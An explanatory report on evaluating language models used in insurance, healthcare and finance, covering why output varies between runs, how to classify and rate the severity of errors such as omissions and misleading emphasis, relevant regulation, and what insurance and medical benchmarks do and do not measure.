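# Evaluating Language Models in Insurance, Healthcare and Finance, and Why Qualitative Accuracy Is Hard to Measure

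## What qualitative accuracy means, with an example case

Insurers, hospitals and banks use large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to read long documents and to write text that staff and customers act on. Evaluating a model means finding out how far people can rely on that text. Part of the work is checking whether details such as dates, doses and interest rates are correct and reporting the share that are. It is harder to judge whether the text gives the right overall impression. A text can get every date and dose right and still give an underwriter (the insurance employee who decides whether to accept an applicant, and on what terms) the wrong idea of the applicant.

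These systems are already in wide use. EIOPA (2026), the European Union's insurance supervisor, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found nearly two-thirds using generative AI, though most were still at the trial stage. The risk insurers cited most often was inaccurate output. Two years earlier, in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 75% of firms reported using some kind of AI, and foundation models, the broad family that includes language models, made up 17% of the uses.

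### How a language model produces text

A large language model is a program that continues text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, explains that developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections whenever it makes a mistake. A further round of training rewards the kinds of answer that people prefer. Nobody needs to write a rule that a summary mentioning chest pain must also give the test results.

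The model computes a probability for every token, meaning a word or a piece of one, that could come next in the text so far. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Suppose that after "She went to hospital with chest pain" a full stop has a probability of 60% and a comma 40%, and that the comma always leads to "but the tests were normal". Ten runs on the same record would then give about six summaries without the test results and four with them.

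A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Even at zero, where the software always takes the most likely token, the output can vary between runs. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Servers process many users' requests in batches, whose size depends on how busy the server is, and a different batch size can change the order of addition. If two tokens are almost tied, that can be enough to swap them, and everything after the swap may differ. According to the blogger kingson4wu, the company ran one prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs, so an evaluator who runs a test case once sees only one of many possible outputs. When engineers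 kept the order of computation constant, all 1,000 outputs were identical. Insurers often won't be able to make that change themselves, because they rely heavily on outside suppliers for their models, according to EIOPA.

### Four kinds of output

What counts as a good output depends on what the text is for. Most uses in the three industries fall under four heads.

| Output | Insurance | Healthcare | Finance |
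|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted facts | Diagnoses and dates from a medical report | Current medicines from a patient's record | Figures from a company's filings |
| Summaries | A doctor's report, condensed for an underwriter | Past notes, condensed before an appointment | A credit file, condensed for a loan officer |
| Explanations | Why a policy does not cover a claim | A discharge summary in everyday language | Why a bank declined a loan |
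| Recommendations | Accept, refer or decline an applicant | How soon a patient should see a doctor | Which savings product to choose |

Extraction is the easiest to judge because the right answer is usually in the document. It is also common. EIOPA's insurers use generative AI to extract data from invoices, audio recordings and medical reports. The Bank of England has language-model tools for extracting and querying data in its supervisory work, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026).

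Katherine Goodman, Paul Yi and Daniel Morgan argued in the medical journal JAMA that there is no correct answer as to which data a clinical summary should include or in what order, and that length, organization and tone can all influence a doctor's decision. *Researchers: AI-Generated Clinical Summaries Need Finetuning* (Healthcare Innovation, 2024) describes their example, in which a radiography report noted chills and a cough, and the summary added the word "fever". The addition completed the familiar pattern of an illness and could have changed both the diagnosis and the treatment.

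An explanation can be easy to read and still be wrong. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence to Transform Inpatient Discharge Summaries to Patient-Friendly Language*, a model rewrote 50 hospital discharge summaries for patients, lowering the reading level from roughly eleventh grade to sixth or seventh grade. That is an improvement, but reading level doesn't measure whether the reasons given in the text are true. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, one AI summary attributed an increase in a patient's diabetes medication to worsening control of the disease. The dose had gone up, but the reason in the record was that the patient had tolerated the lower dose, and the repeat blood test had not yet been done.

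Recommendations matter most directly because a reader may simply follow them, and more people are asking AI for them. *AI advice use among life insurance clients nearly doubles* (Wood, 2026) reports that the share of Australian life-insurance clients using AI for advice rose from 15% to 27% in six months.

### Reference answers and accuracy as a percentage

The standard way to score a model is to write a set of questions, have experts decide the reference answer to each, and compare the model's outputs with those answers. Accuracy is the percentage of questions for which the model's output matches the reference answer.

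*Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (2026) tested 13 models on 300 simulated underwriting tasks and reported correctness scores from 30% to 88%. If each task counts once, the best model got 264 right and 36 wrong. These scores help an insurer choose between models, but they don't show what the 36 errors were or whether they were harmless or ruinous. When recommending insurance products, two of the smaller models, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano, invented products that weren't in the insurer's guidelines 58% to 66% of the time, then asked the underwriter irrelevant questions.

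Graders can calculate an accuracy percentage only if they can mark each output right or wrong. They can do this for "What was the applicant's blood pressure in March?" but not for "Summarize this 90-page file for someone deciding whether to insure the applicant." Many different summaries would be acceptable, and many others would contain no false statements but still be useless or even harmful.

That second kind of task requires what this report calls qualitative accuracy, meaning that the text as a whole, including its emphasis, omissions and tone, gives its reader a correct picture for the decision at hand. Because this depends on the reader and the decision, the same summary can be accurate for one person and misleading for another. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, describe a possible example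 from the University of California, San Diego. Their summarization tool used one fixed set of instructions for every doctor, and they suspected that this caused some of the omissions doctors complained of, because emergency physicians and family doctors look for different things in a chart.

### An invented case

The following case is invented. A woman of 46 applies for income protection insurance, which pays a regular sum if illness or injury stops her from working. Her file contains these facts:

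- She has high blood pressure, for which she receives treatment.
- She went to an emergency department once with chest pain.
- All the heart tests after that visit were normal.
- She made three loan payments late in 2024.
- She has since repaid what she owed.

A language model reads the file and produces this summary for the underwriter:

> The applicant is 46 and is being treated for high blood pressure. They visited the emergency department once for chest pain and made three late loan payments in 2024. The recommendation is to refer the case to a senior underwriter.

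Every statement of fact in the summary is true. But an underwriter who reads only the summary will suspect heart trouble, though tests found none, and money trouble, though it has since been resolved. The recommendation to refer the case will seem sensible to her because the summary omits the two facts that would have made her question it. Referral can harm the applicant, even though it may seem merely cautious. It takes time, and if the senior underwriter also works from the summary, the applicant could end up with a higher price or an exclusion for heart conditions.

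Lawyers call this a half-truth. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), investors complained that a fuel-oil storage company had not disclosed a coming limit on sulfur in shipping fuel. The US Supreme Court held that the securities-fraud rule at issue covers half-truths but not pure omissions. Half-truths are true as far as they go but omit "critical qualifying information". In the Court's example, quoted by SCOTUSblog, a child who ate a whole cake tells a half-truth if he says to his parents that he "had dessert", and makes a pure omission if he doesn't mention the cake at all. The invented summary contains two half-truths, one about her heart and one about her loan.

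An evaluator has to be stricter than the Court, though. The Court defined a pure omission as silence in circumstances that give it no special meaning. Silence in a summary does have meaning, because the underwriter reads the summary in place of the file. If the summary doesn't mention diabetes, she will conclude that the applicant doesn't have it.

The setting is realistic. Aviva (2025), a British insurer, announced a tool that summarizes family doctors' reports, some over 90 pages long, for its life-insurance underwriters, who review the summaries and make the final decision. The company had tested it for eighteen months and on 1,000 cases. Insurance Times reports that Aviva has since extended the tool to critical illness cover, so it can now summarize most individual applications that require a medical report. In its announcement, Aviva promises speed "without compromising accuracy or care"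 but gives no figure for errors or omissions.

The fault in the invented summary is also familiar. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a medical review, warns that a fluent summary may still omit an allergy, an earlier treatment that failed, or "a relevant negative finding". The normal heart tests are such a finding. In San Diego, ten physicians commented on 147 AI summaries of patient charts, and Kahl and colleagues counted 46 complaints of missing information and five of invented or erroneous information. The tool used a March 2023 version of GPT-4 and could handle only about 8,000 tokens at a time, so the counts are a poor guide to current models. However, some of the missing facts were in notes that the tool had processed. One summary left out that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant.

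Human review is the usual answer to such worries, but it works better against some errors than others. A reader can look up a doubtful statement, but an omission is harder to catch because nothing on the page prompts the reader to check. Simple ratings don't reliably reveal omissions either. Physicians marked some of the San Diego summaries as positive, then criticized the same summaries in their written comments. Summaries written by clinicians also have flaws. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated the AI's summary above a colleague's in 25 of 70 cases, and one of those colleagues had left out something significant.

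### Facts, risk framing and stability

The case contains three separate things to judge. The first is the facts. An evaluator has to check whether the file supports each statement and whether the summary includes the statements the underwriter needs. The summary passes the first check but fails the second, so an evaluator who scored only the claims on the page would give it full marks. That oversight is probably serious, judging by misleading text in general. *RCMN* (2026), a study of misleading messages in public life, found that most involved unsupported inference, exaggeration, omission, lost context or misattribution, and that fewer involved outright fabrication.

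A summary could include all five facts and still give the wrong impression of the patient's risk if it opened with "significant cardiac history", recommended urgent referral, and put the normal tests in its last line. These choices are part of risk framing, which is how a text presents a likelihood or danger through its words, numbers, comparisons, hedges and urgency. Even a single word such as "possible" or "likely" can greatly change a reader's estimate of the danger.

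The third is stability. Replacing "high blood pressure" with "hypertension" in the file, or putting the loan history before the medical notes, doesn't change the applicant's risk, so it shouldn't change the recommendation. If the recommendation changes from referral to ordinary processing, at least one of the two is wrong, and an evaluator can tell this without deciding which. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists inconsistent outputs on "identical or similar inputs" among the known weaknesses of current systems. Evaluators look for this inconsistency with matched rewrites of the same case. They also need to run the unchanged file several times, because some of the variation will come from random sampling. Stability alone is little evidence of accuracy, since a model that leaves out the heart tests every time is also stable.

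### Earlier evaluations

Researchers noticed early that automatic scores could miss all this. In *Walking a Tightrope*, Hung, Ben Rim and colleagues (2023) tested small open models and GPT-3.5 on six sets of legal and medical tasks, which involved either answering questions or summarizing documents. They scored factual accuracy with two automatic metrics. QAFactEval measures how much the output overlaps with the reference text, and UniEval combines ratings of coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

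They then read some of the outputs. In one, the model had replied "(Yes, No, Maybe)", which doesn't answer the question. The reply scored 0.5 on QAFactEval and 0.946 on UniEval, both out of 1. The highest average UniEval score for any model in the study on any of the three medical datasets was 0.935. The reply scored well largely because it included the correct answer.

Two safety metrics did worse, scoring every model above 0.94 on every dataset. But Hung and colleagues judged eight of ten randomly chosen medical answers to be problematic, and three of ten legal answers. One medical answer began "Based on the pictures you have provided", though the model could not process pictures. Another advised someone with a dog bite to clean the wound, where the reference answer was to get an injection. Cleaning a bite is sound but incomplete advice, so this is the same kind of error as in the insurance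 case. Ten answers is a tiny sample, and eight out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 97%, but even 44% is hard to reconcile with a safety score of 0.95. The scores were high because such metrics are good at detecting toxic language, and bad medical advice usually doesn't contain any.

The models in that study are long obsolete, and their error rates are out of date. The problem with the metrics remains, because a detector of rude language gets no better at spotting bad advice when a stronger model writes it.

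Later work is closer to the industries' own tasks. *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* simulates an underwriter whom the model can question. *Design, Results and Industry Implications* (2025), another insurance benchmark, reports weak actuarial calculation, marketing text that falls short of the regulations, and underwriting and claims decisions that fail to connect the insurer's rules with the customer's needs. The result most relevant to qualitative accuracy comes from *INSEva* (2025), a Chinese insurance benchmark that scores answers separately for faithfulness (whether the source documents support everything in the answer) and completeness. It found a trade-off between the two. One possible reason is that every extra sentence is another chance to be wrong. A model can therefore protect its faithfulness score by writing less, and the summary of the 46-year-old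 applicant would score perfectly on that measure.

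## Deciding which errors matter most

A faithfulness score counts a wrong appointment time and a wrong dose as one error each, so an evaluator has to decide before testing which errors to look for and how serious each would be. Few researchers assess severity. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarization, cites a review of 30 such studies, only one of which analyzed how the model's errors could harm patients.

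Listing the errors in advance helps because the list determines what the test cases must contain. Evaluators can check whether a model leaves out allergies only if some of the test records include one. A list also keeps graders from deciding what counts as an error after they have read the output, when a fluent summary may already have swayed them.

### Eight kinds of error

In *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique*, Roy and Singh (2026) tested a model on 500 business insurance applications. The alarm and wiring examples below come from their results, and the other examples are invented.

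| Error | Insurance | Healthcare | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | Says a building has a monitored alarm, which the application never mentions | Lists a penicillin allergy the patient never reported | Cites a bankruptcy that isn't in the credit file |
| Contradiction of the source | Says the insurer rejected an earlier claim that it paid | Tells a patient to stop a blood thinner the doctor continued | Calls a fixed-rate mortgage variable |
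| Omission | Leaves out that the owner must update a building's 1970 wiring | Leaves out a failed earlier treatment | Leaves out that a borrower has repaid the arrears |
| Overstated scope | "The policy covers water damage", when it covers burst pipes but not floods | Applies a finding about adults to a child | "No withdrawal fees", when that holds only after the first year |
| Wrong emphasis | Opens with one old claim and ends with ten years without any | Opens with a mild rash and ends with unexplained weight loss | Opens with a bonus interest rate and ends with its expiry date |
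| Misstated likelihood | Calls a 5% chance of a claim "likely" | Calls a side effect "rare" when one patient in ten gets it | Says a fund "rarely" loses money when it lost money in four of the last ten years |
| Misplaced urgency | Tells a customer to report a theft "when convenient", though the policy allows 24 hours | Suggests a routine appointment for sudden weakness on one side | Tells a customer to sell today, with no reason to hurry |
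| Unsuitable recommendation | Life insurance for someone with no dependents or debts | Ibuprofen for a patient with kidney disease | A five-year bond for someone who needs the money next year |

The categories overlap. In one of Roy and Singh's cases, a restaurant stated on its application that it served no alcohol, but the attached menu listed a full bar. The model missed the conflict and recommended accepting the restaurant at standard rates. One grader might call this a contradiction of the menu, and another might call it the omission of a fact the underwriter needed. Graders should agree on a rule before they start, or their counts won't match. The harm is the same under either label, because the insurer would be covering a bar at a restaurant's rate.

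### Rating severity

Severity is how much harm an error would do if someone acted on it. An evaluator rates it by working through the likely chain of events. For example, the summary for the invented applicant in the previous section mentioned chest pain but left out the normal heart tests.

The rater first considers who will act on the text. Here it is an underwriter, and the summary is her only source of information unless she opens the file. The omission would matter much less if the summary went to the applicant, who already knows her test results.

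The next question is what that person would do. The underwriter would probably refer the case, and the insurer might then exclude heart conditions from the policy. An error that wouldn't change what anyone does, such as a misspelled hospital name, is minor even if every reader notices it.

The rater then asks whether someone would catch the error in time. The senior underwriter might look up the test results or work from the same summary. It is safer to assume nobody will catch an error unless the insurer's normal process includes a check that would find it.

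Finally, the rater considers whether the harm can be undone. The insurer can remove an unfair exclusion if the applicant complains. If she has a heart attack first, she could spend months without an income while she disputes the insurer's refusal to pay. This error is serious, but not the worst kind. If a discharge letter leaves out the instruction to restart a blood thinner, the patient may follow the letter without anyone checking it, and a stroke can do permanent damage. Both errors are omissions, so the type of error doesn't determine how severe it is.

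Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, used a more formal scale, adapted from safety rules for medical devices. Its five levels of consequence range from a brief minor injury to one patient up to several deaths, with one death on the second-highest level. They combined the consequence with how often the error occurred in a batch of 25 notes, rated from "very low" (under 1%) to "very high" (over 90%). A batch this small can't show that a fatal error is rare, because one error in 25 notes is already 4%, and finding none is compatible with a true rate as high as 11%.

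### Errors in opposite directions

A model that advises people about symptoms can under-triage, by telling someone who is having a heart attack to stay home, or over-triage, by sending someone with heartburn to an emergency department. An accuracy score weights the two errors equally.

Suppose an evaluator decides that a missed emergency is as bad as 50 needless visits. Two models each advise 1,000 people and make 50 mistakes, so both are 95% accurate. Model A misses 10 emergencies and causes 40 needless visits, so its mistakes are as bad as 10 × 50 + 40 = 540 needless visits. Model B misses 40 emergencies and causes 10 needless visits, so its mistakes are as bad as 40 × 50 + 10 = 2,010 needless visits, nearly four times as many.

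The same 50-to-1 ratio determines when cautious advice is correct. If the chance of an emergency is *p*, the average harm from telling the person to stay home is 50*p*, and the average harm from sending them in is 1 − *p*. Sending them in is better whenever *p* is above 1/51, or about 2%. Just above that threshold, the advice to go in is right even though about 50 of every 51 visits turn out to be needless. The ratio shouldn't be set too high, though, because needless visits take up staff and beds that other patients need.

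An insurer bears the loss when it accepts a risky customer too cheaply, while a customer it wrongly declines may have to go without cover. Roy and Singh's model, working alone, would have wrongly accepted 18 risky cases out of 500. When they had the model criticize and revise its own drafts, wrongful acceptances fell to 5 and wrongful declines fell from 2% to 1%. The cases were tidier than real applications, and they describe their results as upper bounds on what an insurer would see in practice.

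They also call excessive caution "arguably a safer failure mode" and give lost business as its drawback. That is reasonable from the insurer's point of view, but a daycare owner who can't open without liability insurance would disagree. An evaluator should therefore write down whose losses the severity rating includes.

### Inventions and omissions

Asgari and colleagues compared the two most familiar kinds of error in unusual detail. They had a 2023 version of GPT-4 write clinical notes from transcripts of mock consultations with family doctors. They produced 450 notes in 18 experiments of 25 transcripts each, mostly to compare different instructions to the model. Two doctors checked each sentence of a note against the transcript and each sentence of the transcript against the note, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. An error counted as "major" if it could change the patient's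 diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected.

| | Inventions | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors found | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Errors rated major | 84 (44% of inventions) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Asgari and colleagues conclude that inventions are more likely than omissions to cause harm. Individually, they are, since 44% of inventions were major, compared with 16.7% of omissions. But omissions were so much more common that they made up 286 of the 370 major errors (77%), so a hospital that checked its notes only for inventions would miss most of the major errors.

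The percentages also make the errors seem rarer than they were. The average note had 29 sentences, so an error rate of 1.47% of sentences means about two invented statements in every five notes. The 3.45% is a share of everything said in the consultation, relevant or not, so the model omitted a larger share of the facts that mattered.

About 30% of the invented statements denied something relevant that came up in the consultation. These contradictions worried the researchers most. They mostly appeared in the plan, the part of the note that sets out next steps for colleagues and patients.

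Changing the model's instructions greatly affected the number of major errors. In one comparison, the new instructions told the model to include all important negatives, such as the absence of a fever. Along with other changes, this cut major omissions from 24 to 10 across the 25 notes and major inventions from 4 to 1. A separate series of changes cut major omissions from 61 to none. But when the model had to break the transcript into individual facts before writing the note, major inventions rose from 4 to 25.

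The overall rates therefore average the results of good and bad instructions, and don't describe any one product. The best results may overstate performance, because the researchers refined their instructions on the same small set of consultations they used for scoring. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, the company whose product they were improving. Clinicians who wrote notes from the transcripts also made errors, inventing slightly more than the model and omitting less.

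Omissions dominated even more in *NOHARM*, a test of medical advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) adapted 100 real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. One was about a 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer who had reacted severely to an infusion of her cancer drug. A stronger answer was to cancel the next dose and refer her urgently to an allergist, while a weaker one was to go ahead with the infusion, with precautions.

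Wu and colleagues listed 4,249 things a doctor might do across the 100 cases, and three physicians rated each from 1 to 9. A 9 meant that omitting the action could cause severe harm, and a 1 meant that taking it could cause severe harm. Ratings from 4 to 6 meant the action's value was uncertain. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians gave the extreme rating. The researchers also used these ratings as weights in a total score.

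The 2026 revision of the paper reports on 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. Their advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so the worst system's rate was only about a third lower.

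Some of those omissions are debatable. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that many concerned counseling and follow-up, which a doctor might not expect the answer to cover. Their automated grader often marked an action as missing when the answer only implied it. The ratings also depend on the assumption that the doctor treats the advice as complete. All this probably inflates the 80%. But Asgari and colleagues found 77% for a different task, with a different model and way of counting, so one team's grading is unlikely to be the only reason omissions dominate.

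Omissions can also cluster in particular subjects. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from omissions in 60 medical scenarios from 0 (best) to 4. GPT-5.2 scored 0 in several urgent scenarios, but it scored 4 in one about harm reduction (limiting the damage from risky behavior), where four of the five other models scored 1. Many of these scores rest on a single response, so the 4 may be partly bad luck, but an average over all 60 scenarios would hide it.

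### What regulators already treat as an error

Some wording errors break the law, so an evaluator should rate them as serious even when the harm in a single case looks small. In the US, for example, Regulation B requires a lender that refuses credit to give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, it isn't enough to cite "internal standards or policies" or a failure to reach the qualifying score. The official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered". A lender that uses credit scoring may not leave out a principal reason.

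Suppose a bank refuses a loan because the applicant already owes too much, but the refusal letter, written by a language model, gives the reason as "limited credit history". That reason is common and plausible. The decision to refuse may be correct, but the letter breaks the rule that lenders must give the actual reason, and the applicant may spend a year building a credit history when she should be paying off debt.

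A letter can also comply with the rule and still be unhelpful. The commentary allows a lender to write "length of residence" without saying that the applicant's was too short. Compliance is therefore necessary for qualitative accuracy but not sufficient.

In late 2026, lenders still had to give specific reasons for refusing credit, although related guidance and rules had changed. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the bureau withdrew two circulars on refusal notices in May 2025, including one about decisions based on complex algorithms. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes changes that took effect on July 21, 2026, including the removal of the test for lending policies that look neutral but disadvantage some groups. Two organizations sued over these changes in October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*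 (Rouzer, 2026).

From January 1, 2027, banks in Colorado must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data the AI used to deny a loan, and let them correct mistakes, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection.

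For investments, the closest rule to a standard of qualitative accuracy is Rule 2210 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokers. The rule requires brokers' communications to be fair and balanced. It bars them from exaggerating, and from omitting a material fact if the omission would make the text misleading. EU law similarly requires the information insurers give customers to be fair, clear and not misleading, so a statement that is true but misleadingly incomplete can break either rule.

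The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk when they are used to assess people's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud, or to assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Developers of high-risk systems must design them for human oversight and tell the businesses that use them how accurate they are, and by what metrics. These obligations were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment has moved the date to December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). Cooley reports that the amendment has been in force since July 27, 2026.

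It is less clear how the Act applies to a tool that only summarizes a medical file. The Act exempts some systems that do preparatory work, unless they profile people, and insurers and regulators could disagree about whether a summarization tool is exempt. The choice of metric matters too, because a summary with serious omissions can still score high on faithfulness.

Insurance supervisors have issued broader guidance. In August 2025 EIOPA published an opinion on how existing insurance law applies to AI that the Act doesn't class as high-risk, covering fairness, record-keeping, explainability and human oversight. In the US, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) adopted a model bulletin in December 2023 for state regulators to issue. Under the bulletin, insurers should match their controls to the kind of decision, the possible harm to consumers and how much humans are involved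 in the final decision. An insurer that has rated the severity of its model's errors has already done much of this work. Neither document sets a maximum error rate, so each insurer has to decide how many errors of each severity it will accept.

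## Choosing test cases

Once evaluators have listed the errors that matter, they need test cases in which those errors can occur. They draw their cases from four main sources, which overlap because many published benchmarks consist of exam questions.

| Source | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | Whether a model knows the textbook facts | Whether it finds the facts that matter in a long, messy file |
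| Published benchmarks | How models compare on the same tasks | Whether a model follows one firm's own rules |
| Vignettes (short written cases) by experts | How a model handles a rare situation with a known answer | Whether it can pick out the relevant facts, because the expert has already done so |
| Records of real work | How a model copes with the files it will actually receive | How it handles dangers too rare to turn up in the sample |

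### What exam scores measure

A test of "medical knowledge" may measure something else, such as skill at multiple-choice exams. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology. Psychologists can't measure depression directly, so they have to show that the scores on a questionnaire track it. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 papers on language-model benchmarks, warns that a high score on a test with low construct validity may be irrelevant or even misleading.

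In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) found that 60% of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models relied on exam-based benchmarks. They then compared the most popular one, MedQA, with hospital records. MedQA consists of multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams, each built around a patient vignette. For each question, the researchers found ten doctors' notes that had the correct answer, a drug or a diagnosis, in the assessment and plan. If MedQA measures usable medical knowledge, a model that answers a question correctly should usually also give the correct answer for the matching patients.

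Across the seven models compared, the correlation between the exam ranking and the real-case ranking was about zero. GPT-4 came second on the exam, with 71% of questions right, but sixth on the real cases, with 28%. Llama 3 came sixth on the exam, with 54%, and first on the real cases, with 48%. Even on patients who matched exam questions GPT-4 had answered correctly, its accuracy was 29%, so a correct exam answer barely predicted whether it would get a matching real case right.

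Seven models are too few for a firm conclusion, and GPT-4 often gave no answer at all on the real notes, so 28% may understate its ability. The matching was also crude, because two patients on the same drug can present quite different problems. But one likely cause of the gap applies to any exam, which is that a vignette contains only what the reader needs, while real notes are full of irrelevant detail. In the invented insurance case, the hard part was noticing that the normal heart tests mattered, which an exam writer would have done for the model.

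In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. The medical facts hadn't changed, so a model that reasoned its way to the original answer should have been able to reject the remaining options.

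All six models did worse on the altered test. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.65% to 83.82%, o3-mini from 95.59% to 79.41%, and Llama-3.3-70B from 80.88% to 42.65%. Bedi and colleagues see this as a sign that the models partly match familiar patterns. That is plausible, but it is also harder to be sure that every option is wrong than to choose the best one. No doctors took the altered test for comparison.

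The two smallest drops came from DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the only models in the study trained to reason at length before answering. Leading models now do this routinely, so the effect is probably smaller today, though it may not have disappeared. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) proposes the same test for future work but doesn't report a result for GPT-5. It also warns that models may have seen public exam questions in training, in which case they can recall the answers.

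A simpler problem with exams is that strong models all pass them. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok-4 scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from Japan's national medical exam, with no significant differences. Newer models have since replaced all four. A hospital can still use an exam to rule out a weak model, but not to choose among strong ones.

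### Three insurance benchmarks

*Design, Results and Industry Implications* describes CUFEInse, a benchmark from China's Central University of Finance and Economics. Its developers asked insurers about their most common difficulties, and insurance faculty wrote the questions. Other specialists reviewed them to remove ambiguous ones. The benchmark has 14,430 questions in five dimensions, and the developers tested 11 models on it.

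| Dimension | Questions | Lowest and highest score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Theory, including law and actuarial science | 5,254 | 66.8–88.0 |
| Understanding of the business, from application to claim | 4,448 | 74.8–92.5 |
| Safety and compliance | 1,331 | 65.6–86.8 |
| Tasks for an assistant, such as comparing products | 2,081 | 66.5–86.9 |
| Logical rigor, such as calculating benefits | 1,316 | 82.2–96.2 |

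Each dimension makes up a fifth of the total score, so one compliance question counts about four times as much as one theory question. This stops textbook knowledge from dominating the result, but the averages still hide large differences between topics. GPT-4o scored 79.7 overall and 72.4 for theory, but 29.8 on actuarial questions, which involve calculating premiums and reserves. Most of the other models also scored below 40 on these.

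Models were also weak at writing compliant marketing copy, with scores ranging from 46.8 to 83.2. Typical failures included promising to pay "upon diagnosis" without mentioning the exclusions. Models struggled with underwriting and claims decisions too. One version of Qwen3 scored 60.5 because it failed to combine a customer's declared high blood pressure with the product's rules about the condition. An underwriter would need that skill to assess the 46-year-old applicant.

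*INSEva*, by researchers at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group and several universities, is larger, with 38,704 items in eight business areas. The researchers collected material from professional exams, regulatory standards and internal business records, and ten insurance experts checked the reference answers to the open questions. The researchers tested eight models.

| Business area | Items | Format | Lowest and highest score (%) |
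|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance knowledge | 1,336 | Multiple choice | 80.3–90.2 |
| Medicine for insurance | 9,447 | Multiple choice, true/false | 72.5–80.9 |
| Understanding customers and policies | 7,916 | Multiple choice | 76.4–85.4 |
| Logical reasoning | 3,923 | Multiple choice, true/false | 56.7–73.7 |
| Professional exams | 7,932 | Multiple choice | 67.2–87.1 |
| Safety and compliance | 3,417 | True/false | 70.2–80.5 |
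| Marketing | 1,651 | Multiple choice | 85.6–95.7 |
| Customer service conversations | 3,082 | Written answers | 70.7–86.9 for faithfulness, 81.0–89.5 for completeness |

Only the items in the last row, 8% of the total, require the model to write anything, and the trade-off between faithfulness and completeness appears there. The other 92% can't be used to test whether a text misleads its reader. Some items also have little to do with most insurers' work. The medical items include diagnosing sick pets, and the professional exams include one for veterinarians. These make sense for a company that sells pet insurance, but a life insurer should leave them out.

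Marketing was the easiest area in INSEva, but writing compliant marketing copy was among the hardest tasks in CUFEInse. INSEva's marketing items are multiple choice and include sorting customers by how likely they are to buy, while the CUFEInse items test whether marketing copy follows the rules. A vendor could truthfully advertise a 95% score in "insurance marketing" for a model that writes illegal advertisements.

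Both benchmarks tested models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so their scores understate what current systems can do. The actuarial weakness has probably shrunk most. In CUFEInse, the reasoning version of one Qwen3 model scored 53.8 on actuarial questions, while the version without reasoning scored 37.0. It is less clear how much compliance has improved, because compliance questions depend on knowing a particular country's current rules. Most models were still weak at logical reasoning on about 4,000 INSEva questions translated into English, but these questions still test Chinese insurance practice.

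UNDERWRITE, the benchmark in *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments*, is the closest of the three to an underwriter's job. Each of its 300 tasks is a conversation in which the model being tested assists an underwriter at a fictional insurer, All National Insurance, and can consult the company's guidelines and a database. GPT-4.1 plays the underwriter and reveals at most two facts about the applicant per reply, so the tested model has to ask the right questions.

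The six types of task include deciding whether the insurer wants a certain kind of business, what other cover to offer, and how high to set the policy's limits. One of the harder types is deciding whether an applicant counts as a small business. The assistant must find the applicant's industry code, convert it from the 2022 version of the coding system to the 2012 version, look up whether the size limit for that industry depends on revenue or number of employees, and then ask the underwriter for that figure.

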